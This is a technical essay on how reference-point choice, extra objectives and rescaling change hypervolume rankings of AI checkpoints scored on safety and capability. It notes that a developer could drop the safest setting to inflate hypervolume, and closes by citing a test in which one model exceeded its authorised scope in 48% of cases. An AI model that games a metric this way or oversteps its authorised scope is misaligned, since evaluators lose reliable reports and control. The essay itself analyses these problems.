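Suppose the evaluator adds honesty as a third objective. Lowering the safety reference by an amount a then adds a slab of thickness a to each checkpoint's hypervolume. The slab's face is the area the checkpoint covers on a plot of capability against honesty, ignoring safety. One checkpoint's lead in hypervolume over another therefore changes by a times its lead in that area. Many configurations can contribute to the area, not just the extreme ones.

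If the evaluator lowers all three references by the same amount t, slabs form on three sides, with bars along the edges where they meet and a cube in the corner. The cube cancels, which leaves

change in lead = t × (sum of the leads in the three two-objective areas) + t² × (sum of the leads in the three best scores),

with the areas taken from the old reference point. Equal best scores no longer make the lead independent of the reference point, because the areas can still differ. The break-even points generally form a curved surface instead of a straight line.

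Auger, Bader and Brockhoff (2010), in *Theoretically Investigating Optimal µ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator*, describe the region that only one point dominates. With two objectives, this region is a rectangle whose size is determined by the point's nearest neighbours. With three, it is a box with stepped pieces cut away, and any number of other points can affect its shape. If the point has the worst score on some objective, the region is a column with a stepped cross-section that runs along that objective's axis to the reference point. Moving the reference point farther out along that axis lengthens the column.

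In *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022) compared four sets of 66 points and found that each set had the largest hypervolume at some reference point. All the points lie exactly on the same flat triangular front with three objectives, so the sets differ only in how their points are spread out. Each objective runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the reference point has the same value r on all three, where r = 1 is the nadir point. The comparison covered values of r from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01.

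The formula above explains where the winner changes. The first three columns of numbers follow from how Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang constructed the sets, and the last column is their experimental result.

| Position of the 66 points | Volume from r = 1 | Area for each pair of objectives | Best score, as distance from 1 | Range of r in which the set wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the triangle only | 0.1302 | 0.3905 | 0.846 | 1.00 to 1.05 |
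| Evenly spread | 0.1200 | 0.4500 | 1 | 1.06 to 1.29 |
| Mostly on the edges | 0.1020 | 0.4706 | 1 | 1.30 to 6.08 |
| On the edges only | 0 | 0.4773 | 1 | 6.09 to 10 |

The best scores in the last two rows are equal, so the t² term vanishes. The edges-only set starts 0.1020 behind and gains about 0.0201, three times the difference in area, for each unit that r moves outwards. It should catch up at r = 6.088, and in the experiment it takes the lead between 6.08 and 6.09. The same calculation puts the other two changes of lead at 1.0505 and 1.291, which is also where the experiment found them.

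Most people would probably pick the evenly spread set as the best description of the front. It wins only between 1.06 and 1.29.

### The shape of the frontier

In the same experiment on an inverted triangle, the evenly spread set has the larger hypervolume at every reference point. *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* (Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference by looking at the corners.

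On a triangular front, each corner is worst on one objective and best on the other two. In the example, one configuration would have the lowest safety but the highest capability and honesty. On the capability–honesty plot, that configuration alone covers the whole area that all the configurations cover together. Two checkpoints that share all three corners therefore have equal areas and equal best scores, so moving the reference point outwards doesn't change the lead.

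On an inverted triangular front, each corner is best on one objective and worst on the other two, so the safest configuration would also be the least capable and the least honest. When such a front is plotted on any two objectives, no single point covers the whole area. Every point along an edge of the triangle adds hypervolume, and adds more as the reference point moves away. Ishibuchi and colleagues searched for the set of 50 points with the largest hypervolume on such a front. The points they found were all inside the triangle for r = 1, but all except one were on or near the edges for r = 10.

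They then compared seven sets of 91 points on each front, using eleven reference points between r = 1.01 and r = 2. On the inverted front, four different sets had the largest hypervolume for at least one reference point. On a curved version of that front, the evenly spread set had the largest hypervolume only from r = 1.6 upwards. On the flat and curved triangular fronts, it had the largest hypervolume at every reference point.

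The effect grows quickly with more objectives. Ishibuchi and colleagues placed 1,001 evenly spaced points on an inverted front with five objectives and calculated the volume that each point alone contributes. The table gives these contributions as multiples of that of a point inside the front, and its last five columns are for different values of r.

| Objectives on which the point is worst | Number of points | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
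|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (extreme points) | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 | 16 | 625 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 125 |
| 2 | 360 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 | 420 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 (inside the front) | 126 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On most objectives, a point's contribution extends to a neighbour 0.1 away. On any objective where the point is worst, it extends to the reference point instead, a distance of r − 1. At r = 1.5 this distance is five times the gap between neighbours. An extreme point is worst on four objectives, so its contribution is 5⁴ = 625 times that of an inside point. The 126 inside points account for the entire sum of the 1,001 individual contributions at r = 1.0 but only 0.5% of it at r = 1.5.

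On the triangular front with five objectives, the extreme points' contributions over the same range rise only from 0 to 5 times that of an inside point. The other 996 points' contributions don't change.

Ishibuchi and colleagues also found the inverted shape outside artificial test functions, in a knapsack problem with 500 items and three objectives. Zitzler and Thiele first tried hypervolume on this kind of problem. A car-safety design problem had a mixture of the two shapes. In both problems, the 50 points selected to give a large hypervolume shifted towards the edges as the reference point moved away.

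The reference point matters most when being best on one objective means being worst on the others. Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021), in *Hypervolume-Optimal µ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions*, call this kind of front triangular. They maximise every objective, as this comparison of checkpoints does. Which front is called triangular depends on whether objectives are maximised or minimised, so readers who apply these results to safety and capability scores should check the direction first.

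It is an open question which of these shapes a language model's configurations tend to form. For example, a model that refuses nearly everything could have a high or low honesty score, depending on how the test treats refusals. The experiments above concern optimisation problems, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens for AI checkpoints.

### Objectives that rise and fall together

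Adding an objective can also skew the comparison if the new one largely repeats an old one. Shang and colleagues analyse a front on which two of three objectives always have equal scores while the third conflicts with both. The equal pair could be two capability tests, and the third objective could be safety. If the reference point is −0.5 on each objective, three evenly spaced points, (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0), have individual contributions in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5, so the most capable point contributes five times as much as the safest. With a single capability test, all three would contribute equally.

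Adding a redundant test can reverse the ranking of the two checkpoints in the running example. If the evaluator adds a second capability test on which every configuration gets the same score as on the first, the new test provides no new information about the checkpoints. With the reference point at the origin, however, checkpoint 1's hypervolume becomes 0.4558 and checkpoint 2's becomes 0.4561, which puts checkpoint 2 ahead by 0.0003. Duplicating the safety test instead leaves checkpoint 1 ahead, 0.5477 to 0.5406.

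AI researchers already use hypervolumes with more than two objectives. *APEX* (2026), a paper on training image generators, tracks four. It uses the base model's scores as the reference point for its main results and a set of early-training scores to analyze progress during training. *APEX* acknowledges that the choice affects how to interpret the numbers and says that the early-training reference point makes later, smaller improvements easier to see. That is a sensible reason, but a ranking of checkpoints under one reference point may not hold under the other.

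### Checking a whole range at once

Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang suggest calculating the hypervolume from several reference points, such as r = 1.2 and r = 2.0, and using an additional measure if the results disagree. With two objectives, this works well for reference points along a straight line. The lead changes linearly, so a checkpoint that leads at both ends also leads everywhere between them. With three or more objectives, agreement at two such points is weaker evidence, because the t and t² terms can have opposite signs and the lead can switch to the other checkpoint and back between the two points.

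A better check is to choose the lowest and highest plausible reference values for each objective and calculate the lead at every combination of them. There are four combinations with two objectives, eight with three and 32 with five. If no configuration scores below the reference point, the lead changes linearly as the evaluator varies one reference value and holds the others fixed, regardless of the number of objectives. The highest and lowest leads over the whole range therefore occur at these combinations. If the same checkpoint leads at all of them, it leads at every reference point in the range.

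For the running pair, the reference point can range from the origin, (0, 0), to the nadir point, (0.50, 0.40). Checkpoint 1 leads in hypervolume by 0.011 at the origin, but trails by 0.019 at (0.50, 0), by 0.021 at (0, 0.40) and by 0.051 at the nadir point.

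## What do the usual rules for placing the reference point do to a series of checkpoints?

The common placement rules rank the invented pair differently. Checkpoint 1 ranks higher with the origin as the reference point, checkpoint 2 ranks higher with the nadir point, and either can rank higher under a rule based on the worst result so far. Most of the rules also calculate the reference point from the results, so adding a new checkpoint can change the order of two older ones.

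### The origin

The origin suits scores that have a meaningful zero, and no later result can move it. But it gives the extreme configurations a lot of credit. With the origin as the reference point, checkpoint 1's most capable configuration adds an area of 0.135 that its other two configurations don't cover, compared with 0.072 for its safest configuration and 0.045 for the middle one.

When scores are rescaled, a reference point at the origin can represent the worst observed score on each objective. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) compares seven alignment methods for language models on three objectives. It rescales each score so that the minimum becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1, then measures hypervolume from (0, 0, 0), which corresponds to the minimum raw scores. If an evaluator takes those minima from the results under comparison,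 adding a result with a lower score on any objective will move the reference point.

### The nadir point

In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) train simulated robots to pursue several goals under safety constraints. For each task, they pool the results of all the algorithms, discard the dominated ones, and set the reference point at the lowest remaining score on each objective, which is the nadir point of the pooled frontier. They prefer this procedure because it leaves nothing to the evaluator's discretion.

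It gives credit for strength in the middle of the frontier but not at the two ends. Kim and colleagues point out that an algorithm can even get a hypervolume of zero if other algorithms' results dominate all of its own.

Auger and colleagues mention publications that use the nadir point of the solution set under investigation as the reference point. If an evaluator does this separately for each checkpoint, the hypervolumes are not comparable. Checkpoint 1 scores 0.045 from its own nadir point and checkpoint 2 scores 0.030 from its own, (0.60, 0.50), so checkpoint 1 appears to lead. If every configuration of a checkpoint improved by 0.05 on both scores, its nadir point would rise by the same amount and its hypervolume would not change. Hypervolume measured this way is therefore not Pareto compliant.

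### A margin beyond the nadir point

The extreme configurations add no hypervolume when the reference point is the nadir point, so many authors move it slightly further out, but they disagree on how far. Ishibuchi and colleagues collected the reference points used on DTLZ1, a standard test problem whose nadir point is 0.5 on every objective and whose ideal point is zero. One study used the nadir point itself, and others went 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it.

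The table applies these margins to the invented pair. Each margin is a share of the distance between the nadir point and the ideal point of the combined frontier. That distance is 0.48 for safety and 0.42 for capability.

| Margin | Reference point | Checkpoint 1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0.500, 0.400) | −0.051 |
| 1% | (0.495, 0.396) | −0.050 |
| 10% | (0.452, 0.358) | −0.045 |
| 40% | (0.308, 0.232) | −0.026 |
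| 100% | (0.020, −0.020) | +0.011 |

The ranking reverses at a margin of about 82%, and the published margins for this one test problem fall on both sides of that value. Describing a reference point as "slightly worse than the nadir point" is therefore incomplete without the margin.

Auger and colleagues mention another old rule of thumb, which places the reference point 1 unit beyond the worst value on each objective. The size of this step depends on the units. With scores as fractions, the reference point for the pair is (−0.50, −0.60) and checkpoint 1 has the larger hypervolume. With the same scores as percentages, the reference point is (49, 39) and checkpoint 2 has the larger hypervolume.

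### The worst result across all runs

*Which Preferences to Train On?* sets the reference point by taking the lowest score on each objective across all methods and preference weights it tested, then subtracting a tenth of the range. This differs from a nadir point with a 10% margin because the lowest scores can come from dominated results.

A failed run can therefore set the reference point. Suppose the evaluator also tested checkpoint 2 at a faulty setting that scored (0.10, 0.05). Every other configuration of both checkpoints dominates it, so it adds nothing to any hypervolume and doesn't affect the nadir point. But it has the worst score on both objectives, so the reference point moves to (0.10, 0.05), and checkpoint 1 leads by 0.521 to 0.520. Without the faulty run, the reference point is (0.50, 0.40) and checkpoint 2 leads.

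*Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how far out this rule can put the reference point. For most of its benchmarks, it uses the worst point among all proposals from all runs and methods, with a 1% offset. For a two-objective version of DTLZ1, this gives about (511, 529), roughly a thousand times as far out as the nadir point. The largest possible hypervolume is then about 270,000. If two sets of points on the best front both include its ends, their hypervolumes can differ by at most 0.125, which is less than one part in two million of that maximum. With the reference point this far out, hypervolume can show whether a method got close to the front, but it is almost unaffected by how well the method's points fill the front.

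### A random or baseline model

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* compares four search algorithms on problems with up to 5,000 variables. On the largest problems, a reference point based on the pooled results could leave only the best algorithm with a hypervolume above zero. The paper instead sets the reference point by generating random solutions, taking the nadir point of the non-dominated ones, and moving it outwards by a further 10% of the range. Weak algorithms then still get a hypervolume above zero if they do better than chance.

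A multiple-choice capability test has a chance score, but a refusal rate does not, because a model that refuses at random can have any refusal rate.

When the base model is the reference point, as in the main results of *APEX*, a configuration counts only if it beats the base model on every objective. This is a sensible test if the training was supposed to improve everything, but safety training often reduces capability somewhat. Suppose the base model of the invented pair scored (0.30, 0.80). Five of the six configurations have a capability below 0.80, so they add nothing. The sixth, checkpoint 1's most capable configuration, adds 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. Checkpoint 1 therefore has a hypervolume of 0.004, while checkpoint 2 has zero despite its safety gains, because its best capability is 0.76.

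### A margin that depends on the number of points

*Reference Point Specification in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Comparison and Efficient Search* (Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, 2017) derives a margin from two requirements: a set of points spread evenly over a straight front should have a large hypervolume, and no point should contribute much more to it than the others.

They use a front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where lower scores are better, so the ideal point is (0, 0) and the nadir point is (1, 1). They space μ points evenly along it, with one at each end, so neighbouring points differ by 1/(μ − 1) on each objective.

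A point between the ends adds a square whose side is this gap. A point at an end has a neighbour on one side only. On the other side its area extends to the reference point (r, r), a distance of r − 1. The end points therefore add the same area as the others when r − 1 equals the gap, which gives

r = 1 + 1/(μ − 1).

With five points, the gap is 0.25. Each of the three middle points adds 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and each end point adds 0.25 × (r − 1).

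| r | Area added by each end point | Area added by each middle point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0625 |
| 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 |

At r = 1.25, removing any one of the five points reduces the hypervolume by the same amount. This is also the smallest r for which the five points with the largest hypervolume include both ends of the front. At r = 1.1, the best five points have first scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so they miss both ends. Ishibuchi and colleagues recommend using a larger r than the rule gives only if there is a clear reason to regard the extremes as more important.

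The familiar 1% margin agrees with this rule when each set has 101 points. An evaluator of language models may test only a handful of settings, and the margin should then be much larger, at 11% for ten settings, 25% for five and 50% for three. For the invented pair, a 50% margin puts the reference point at (0.26, 0.19), and checkpoint 2 leads by 0.020. Checkpoint 2's configurations then add nearly equal amounts (0.037, 0.030 and 0.031), even though its frontier isn't straight. Checkpoint 1's configurations add less even amounts (0.065, 0.045 and 0.038).

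More objectives require a larger margin, because the same number of points leaves wider gaps along the edges of the front. The general rule is r = 1 + 1/H, where H is the number of gaps along each edge. For m objectives and μ points, H is the largest whole number for which the binomial coefficient C(H + m − 1, m − 1) is no greater than μ. With ten settings (μ = 10), the margin is 11% for two objectives, 33% for three and 100% for five.

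### How well the rule works

Ishibuchi and colleagues tested the rule on sets of points they built themselves, not on the output of rival algorithms. They started with 91 evenly spaced points on a three-objective front and made 20 variants by shrinking or stretching the spacing, from half to one and a half times the original. Shrinking gathers the points in the middle of the front, and stretching pushes more of them onto its edges.

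On a triangular front, the original set had the largest hypervolume at all three tested values of r. On an inverted triangular front, the set with the largest hypervolume depended on r. It had 0.8 times the original spacing at r = 1.01 and 1.35 times at r = 1.5. At r = 13/12, the value the rule gives, the original set and its close variants had the largest hypervolumes. With five objectives and 210 points on an inverted front, the set with the largest hypervolume at r = 1.01 had only 0.55 times the original spacing.

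The rule did worse on the curved inverted front when Ishibuchi and colleagues later compared seven sets. At the tested values nearest to the rule's, a set with its points bunched towards the centre won. The researchers advise special care with fronts of this shape.

They also ran SMS-EMOA, a search algorithm that repeatedly discards the solution that adds the least hypervolume. With 50 solutions on an inverted front with three objectives, the solutions always ended up in a small region of the front at r = 1.01. They were well spread at the rule's value of 1.125, and many were on the edges at r = 2.0. A developer who keeps only the model settings that add the most hypervolume could get similar results, although this experiment did not involve language models.

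The rule assumes a straight front, sets of equal size, and known ideal and nadir points. Someone evaluating language models has to estimate those two points from the checkpoints tested so far, so the reference point still depends on which checkpoints are in the comparison.

### When the largest hypervolume leaves out an extreme

On some fronts, an endpoint is never among the μ points that maximize hypervolume, no matter how far away the reference point is. Auger and colleagues proved under what conditions this happens for two objectives.

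Lower scores are again better. Let the front be a falling curve y = f(x) between x_min and x_max, and let the reference point be (r₁, r₂). Suppose the rightmost chosen point is at x and its neighbour is at x′. The area that only the rightmost point covers is a rectangle of width r₁ − x and height f(x′) − f(x). Moving the point to the right makes the rectangle taller but narrower. The area grows as long as

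(r₁ − x) × |f′(x)| > f(x′) − f(x),

where |f′(x)| is the steepness of the front at x. The condition is hardest to meet when the neighbour is at the far left end. If it holds everywhere on the front even then, the best position for the rightmost point is the right end itself. This is the case whenever r₁ is greater than the largest value of

x + (f(x_min) − f(x)) / |f′(x)|

on the front. Swapping the objectives gives a similar bound on r₂ for the left end.

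If the front is level at its right end, the final step to that end adds almost no height but still loses width, so the best set never includes it. The same applies to the left end if the front is vertical there.

For the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the bound is 2, a margin of 100%, which guarantees both ends for any set of two or more points. The rule of Ishibuchi and colleagues also gives 2 for two points (μ = 2), and a smaller value for more points.

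ZDT1, another standard test problem, has the front f(x) = 1 − √x for x from 0 to 1. This curve is vertical at x = 0, so the best set never includes the left end. For the right end, the steepness is 1/(2√x) and f(0) − f(x) is √x, so the expression becomes x + 2x = 3x. Its largest value is 3, so r₁ must be above 3 for the theorem to guarantee that the best set includes the right end, even though the nadir point is at 1. A smaller r₁ can be enough when the set has many points.

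Flipped so that higher values are better, this front describes a model with safety 1 − x and capability √x. The model has no capability at a safety of 1.00, but a capability of 0.10 at a safety of 0.99. The set of settings with the largest hypervolume never includes the perfectly safe one. It is guaranteed to include the most capable one only if the reference point's safety value is below −2, even though the safety scale starts at 0.

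These theorems are about which settings to choose, not how to score settings that someone has already tested. Testing an extra setting never lowers a checkpoint's hypervolume. But a developer who can report only five settings and wants the largest hypervolume could have a reason to omit the safest one.

*Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, a later paper by Auger, Bader and colleagues, shows that adding points can solve part of the problem. If some reference point causes the set to include the extremes, then any reference point beyond the nadir point will too, once the set is large enough. Auger, Bader and colleagues warn that this may take many points in practice. On a straight front, a 1% margin requires 101 points to include the extremes.

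### A new checkpoint can reorder the old ones

Suppose the evaluator always uses the nadir point of all the checkpoints' combined frontier. After two checkpoints this is (0.50, 0.40), and checkpoint 2 leads. A third checkpoint then adds two configurations, one extremely safe but nearly useless at (0.995, 0.05) and one highly capable but very unsafe at (0.05, 0.90). The first sets a new record for safety and the second for capability, so both join the combined frontier and the nadir point moves to (0.05, 0.05).

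| Checkpoint | Hypervolume before the third arrives | Hypervolume after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.5595 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.5555 |
| 3 | n/a | 0 |

Checkpoint 1 ranks first again, although nobody changed or retested either of the older models. Adding the third checkpoint reversed their order by changing the reference point. The third checkpoint itself has zero hypervolume because each of its configurations equals the new reference point on one objective.

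Checkpoint 1's hypervolume also grows to about twelve times its earlier value, so a reader who compared figures from the two evaluations would wrongly infer a large improvement.

A margin doesn't prevent the reversal. With a 10% margin, checkpoint 2 leads by 0.045 before the third checkpoint is added, and checkpoint 1 leads by 0.016 afterwards.

A much better model causes the opposite problem. Suppose the third checkpoint instead scores (0.99, 0.70), (0.93, 0.80) and (0.85, 0.90). It dominates both older checkpoints, and the nadir point rises to (0.85, 0.70). No older configuration is above this point on both scores, so the hypervolumes of checkpoints 1 and 2 both drop to zero and no longer show which is better. The new checkpoint's own hypervolume is only 0.008, so the best model in the series appears much worse than checkpoint 2, for which the evaluator published 0.096.

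With two objectives, the pooled nadir point can move only when a new checkpoint matches or beats the series record for safety or capability. Developers hope to set such records, so the reference point is most likely to move with the most interesting releases.

A reference point set at the worst result across all runs, by contrast, can only stay where it is or get lower as results accumulate. By the linear rule for two objectives, if an older checkpoint leads another on both best safety and best capability, lowering the reference point can only help the older one in the comparison.

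*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* notes that hypervolumes are very hard to compare when the reference point keeps changing, yet search algorithms change it constantly as they run. Judt, Mersmann and Naujoks (2013), in *Do Hypervolume Regressions hinder EMOA Performance?*, examined whether this does any harm. Earlier work had shown that when SMS-EMOA selects solutions using a moving reference point, the hypervolume measured from a fixed point sometimes falls from one step to the next. Judt and colleagues ran four variants of the algorithm, 50 times each per test problem, and found no significant differences in performance. This is reassuring for people who use hypervolume to guide a search, but the researchers could compare the variants only because they measured them all from the same fixed point. Readers can't make that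 comparison across a series of published values if the reference point moved between them.

### Fixing the reference point in advance

If the evaluator freezes the reference point at (0.50, 0.40), checkpoint 2 stays ahead by 0.096 to 0.045 regardless of which checkpoints are added later. However, any configuration below the frozen point on either score adds no hypervolume. The third checkpoint with the extreme scores therefore gets zero, which seems fair for a model that is either useless or unsafe. But a later configuration at (0.99, 0.39) would also get zero, although it is safer than anything in the first two checkpoints and only 0.01 less capable than checkpoint 1's safest configuration.

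The software has to remove these configurations before it adds up the strips. For example, a configuration at (0.30, 0.20) is 0.20 below the reference point on both scores. If it were left in, multiplying the two negative differences would give it an area of +0.04.

A lower frozen point excludes fewer configurations but gives the extremes more weight. A very distant point also causes rounding errors. Judt and colleagues used fixed reference points as remote as (1000, 1000, 1000). With that point, the computed hypervolume on one problem fell an average of 1,274 times per run, even though the algorithm used the same point to select solutions. It sometimes fell when a solution replaced one it dominated, a change that cannot lower the hypervolume in exact arithmetic. The errors were in the 15th or 16th significant digit. With a reference point of (11, 11, 11) on another problem, there were only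 about five such falls per run. Rounding should not cause this problem for scores between 0 and 1 with a reference point near the origin.

The main argument for choosing the reference point before seeing any results is that the choice can otherwise decide the winner. For the invented pair, switching from (0.07, 0.07) to (0.10, 0.10) changes the winner, and neither point would raise suspicion in a methods section. Choosing early also keeps old figures valid when new checkpoints are added.

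Before the first checkpoint, an evaluator can fix the reference point at the origin, a chance score, the scores of a baseline model tested once, or the minimum scores a deployment requires. The pooled nadir point and the worst result have to be calculated from data, but the evaluator can still freeze them after an initial batch of models.

Some benchmarks already have fixed reference points. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* takes the points for three engineering problems, including one on vehicle safety, from a software library, so other researchers can use the same ones. A similar shared list for safety and capability tests would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

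The setup in *APEX* is closer to a series of checkpoints. Its early-training reference point is (0.38, 0.81, 0.60, 0.50) on the four normalised objectives. The second value is high, and if a later version of the model fell below it, that version's hypervolume would be zero, however much it had improved on the other three objectives.

A frozen point also becomes outdated. As models improve, their scores rise further above it, and more of each hypervolume comes from requirements that every model meets easily. The evaluator may eventually want to replace the point. That is harmless if they recalculate every older checkpoint's hypervolume from the new point, which they can do only if they kept the scores of the individual configurations.

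## When does rescaling safety or capability change the result?

Rescaling a score can change which checkpoint has the larger hypervolume if it makes equal steps unequal. With the reference point at (0.2, 0.2), checkpoint 2 of the invented pair leads by 0.344 to 0.327. If the evaluator puts safety on a logarithmic scale and keeps everything else the same, checkpoint 1 leads by 0.466 to 0.394. Changing only the units of a score can't change which checkpoint leads, provided the evaluator also converts the reference point.

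### Changing the units

A linear rescaling multiplies every score on an objective by the same positive number and may add a constant. The width of each strip under the frontier is a difference between two safety scores, so the constant cancels and every width grows by the same factor. The same is true of heights. If both scores become percentages and the reference point becomes (20, 20), every area is 10,000 times as large. Checkpoint 2 then leads 3,440 to 3,270, and the ratio between the two totals is unchanged.

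Linearly rescaling safety or capability doesn't change which checkpoint has the larger hypervolume, as long as the evaluator applies the same conversion to both checkpoints and the reference point. Guerreiro and colleagues list this among the basic properties of the hypervolume. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, makes the same point about rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1. The result isn't guaranteed to stay the same if the evaluator recalculates the ranges for each new batch of results.

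Subtracting an attack success rate from 1 to get a safety score doesn't change the result either, because it only reverses and shifts the axis. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to extract harmful behaviour that succeed.

### Bending the scale

The logarithmic scale in the opening example replaces each safety score with −log₁₀(1 − safety). If safety is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, 1 − safety is the violation rate. Each tenfold cut in the violation rate then adds one unit, so a safety score of 0.90 becomes 1, 0.99 becomes 2 and 0.999 becomes 3. The reference point's safety coordinate changes from 0.2 to 0.097.

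| Checkpoint | Configuration | Height (capability) | Width, raw | Area, raw | Width, log | Area, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.82) | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.127 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.55) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.398 | 0.139 |
| 1 | (0.98, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 1 | Hypervolume | | | 0.327 | | 0.466 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.76) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.224 | 0.301 | 0.169 |
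| 2 | (0.80, 0.65) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.301 | 0.135 |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.301 | 0.090 |
| 2 | Hypervolume | | | 0.344 | | 0.394 |

The heights are the same on both scales, but the strip between safety scores of 0.80 and 0.98 changes in width. Violations fall tenfold across this strip, which makes up 11% of checkpoint 1's area on the raw scale and 43% on the logarithmic scale.

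A strictly increasing rescaling preserves dominance because it never changes which of two scores is higher. The two checkpoints are incomparable on both scales. In *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022) give a similar example, in which the hypervolume ranking of two fronts reverses when both axes are rescaled nonlinearly. They think people who design and benchmark optimisation methods typically overlook this.

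*On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2025) proves that a smooth, one-to-one transformation preserves the non-dominated configurations of every possible problem only if it applies a strictly increasing function to each objective separately (it may also swap the axes). Mixing the objectives can therefore change the frontier. Suppose an evaluator wants capability to count only to the extent that the model is safe, and multiplies each capability score by the safety score. Checkpoint 1's configurations become (0.98, 0.392), (0.80, 0.440) and (0.50, 0.410). The middle configuration now dominates the most capable one, which drops off the frontier.

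### The exchange rate

Every hypervolume implicitly weights gains in safety against gains in capability. If one configuration's safety rises by a small amount δ, without overtaking the next safer configuration, the hypervolume grows by a strip of width δ. The strip's height is the configuration's capability minus that of the next safer one, which already covers the area below. For the safest configuration, the height is its capability minus the capability reference, because no safer configuration covers part of the strip.

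If capability rises by δ instead, the extra strip lies on top of the configuration's rectangle. Its length is the configuration's safety minus that of the next less safe one, or minus the safety reference for the most capable configuration. Dividing the area gained from safety by the area gained from capability gives the exchange rate, the amount of capability that adds as much area as one unit of safety. The table gives checkpoint 1's exchange rates for very small changes, measured in the original scores.

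| Configuration | Rate on the raw scale | Rate on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.82) | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 | 1.15 |
| (0.80, 0.55) | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.82 |
| (0.98, 0.40) | 0.20 / 0.18 = 1.11 | 4.34 |

On the raw scale, safety is worth less than half as much at the middle configuration as at the safest one, only because of where the neighbouring configurations lie. Nobody chose these exchange rates between safety and capability, and testing another setting nearby changes them. The reference point affects the rate only at the two ends. Moving it to the origin doubles the rate at the safest configuration to 2.22 but leaves the rate in the middle at 0.50.

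Converting safety from a fraction to a percentage doesn't change the trade-off between safety and capability, because one percentage point counts the same as 0.01 did before. A logarithmic scale, −log₁₀(1 − safety), does change the trade-off. It multiplies the area gained from a small increase in safety by 1/((1 − safety) × ln 10), and this multiplier is 25 times as large at a safety of 0.98 as at 0.50.

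### Safety gains near the ceiling

On the raw scale, making a very safe model much safer may add little to its hypervolume. Suppose checkpoint 1's safest configuration improves from 0.98 to 0.999 with no loss of capability, so violations fall twentyfold, from 2% to 0.1%. The added area is the safety gain times the difference in capability between the configuration and the reference point, or 0.019 × 0.20 = 0.0038. Checkpoint 1's hypervolume rises from 0.327 to 0.331, still below checkpoint 2's 0.344.

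Raising safety by the same 0.019 at the other end of the frontier, from 0.50 to 0.519, adds 0.0051 to the hypervolume. This is more than the twentyfold cut in violations adds, even though it only reduces violations from 50% to 48.1%. On the logarithmic scale, the twentyfold cut adds 0.260 and the smaller cut adds only 0.0045.

Whether the raw scale is wrong depends on how the harm arises. Both improvements prevent 19 violations per 1,000 harmful requests. If the number of requests is fixed and each violation does the same damage, the two improvements are equally valuable and should be the same size, as they are on the raw scale.

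If attackers can keep trying, and each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, they need 1/(1 − safety) attempts on average. The improvement at the top raises this average from 50 to 1,000, and the one at the bottom raises it from 2 to about 2.08. With this average as the safety score, checkpoint 1 leads by about 10.5 to 3.3, even without the improvement. The evaluator therefore needs to decide what threat to assume before choosing the scale, and can't infer this from a refusal rate.

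Watanabe describes an extreme version of the problem, in which one objective has a far narrower range than the other. Lower is better on both, and the reference point is (1.1, 1.1). The first objective ranges from 0 to 0.00001 and the second from 0 to 1. Improving the first objective from its worst value to one in the best 1% of its range multiplies the hypervolume by about 1.00001. The same improvement on the second objective multiplies it by (1.1 − 0.01)/(1.1 − 1) = 10.9. A method could therefore get a high hypervolume while ignoring the first objective.

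Rescaling the first objective to run from 0 to 1 would help only if the reference point were also moved closer. If the reference value were rescaled with the objective, it would become 110,000 and the factors would stay the same. Setting it to 1.1 after rescaling would give both objectives a factor of 10.9. Watanabe therefore recommends a tight reference point.

The same can happen with safety scores. If every configuration scores between 0.98 and 0.999 and the reference safety is zero, the differences between them account for at most about 2% of the area. With a reference of 0.97, raising a single configuration's safety from 0.98 to 0.999 nearly triples its area. But a configuration with a safety of 0.96 then adds no hypervolume, and checkpoint 2 in the invented pair would have a hypervolume of zero.

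### Zeros and caps

A logarithmic safety scale gives no finite score to a model that makes no mistakes. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives safety scores of 0.52 and 1.00, while taking their negative base-10 logarithms gives 0.32 and infinity.

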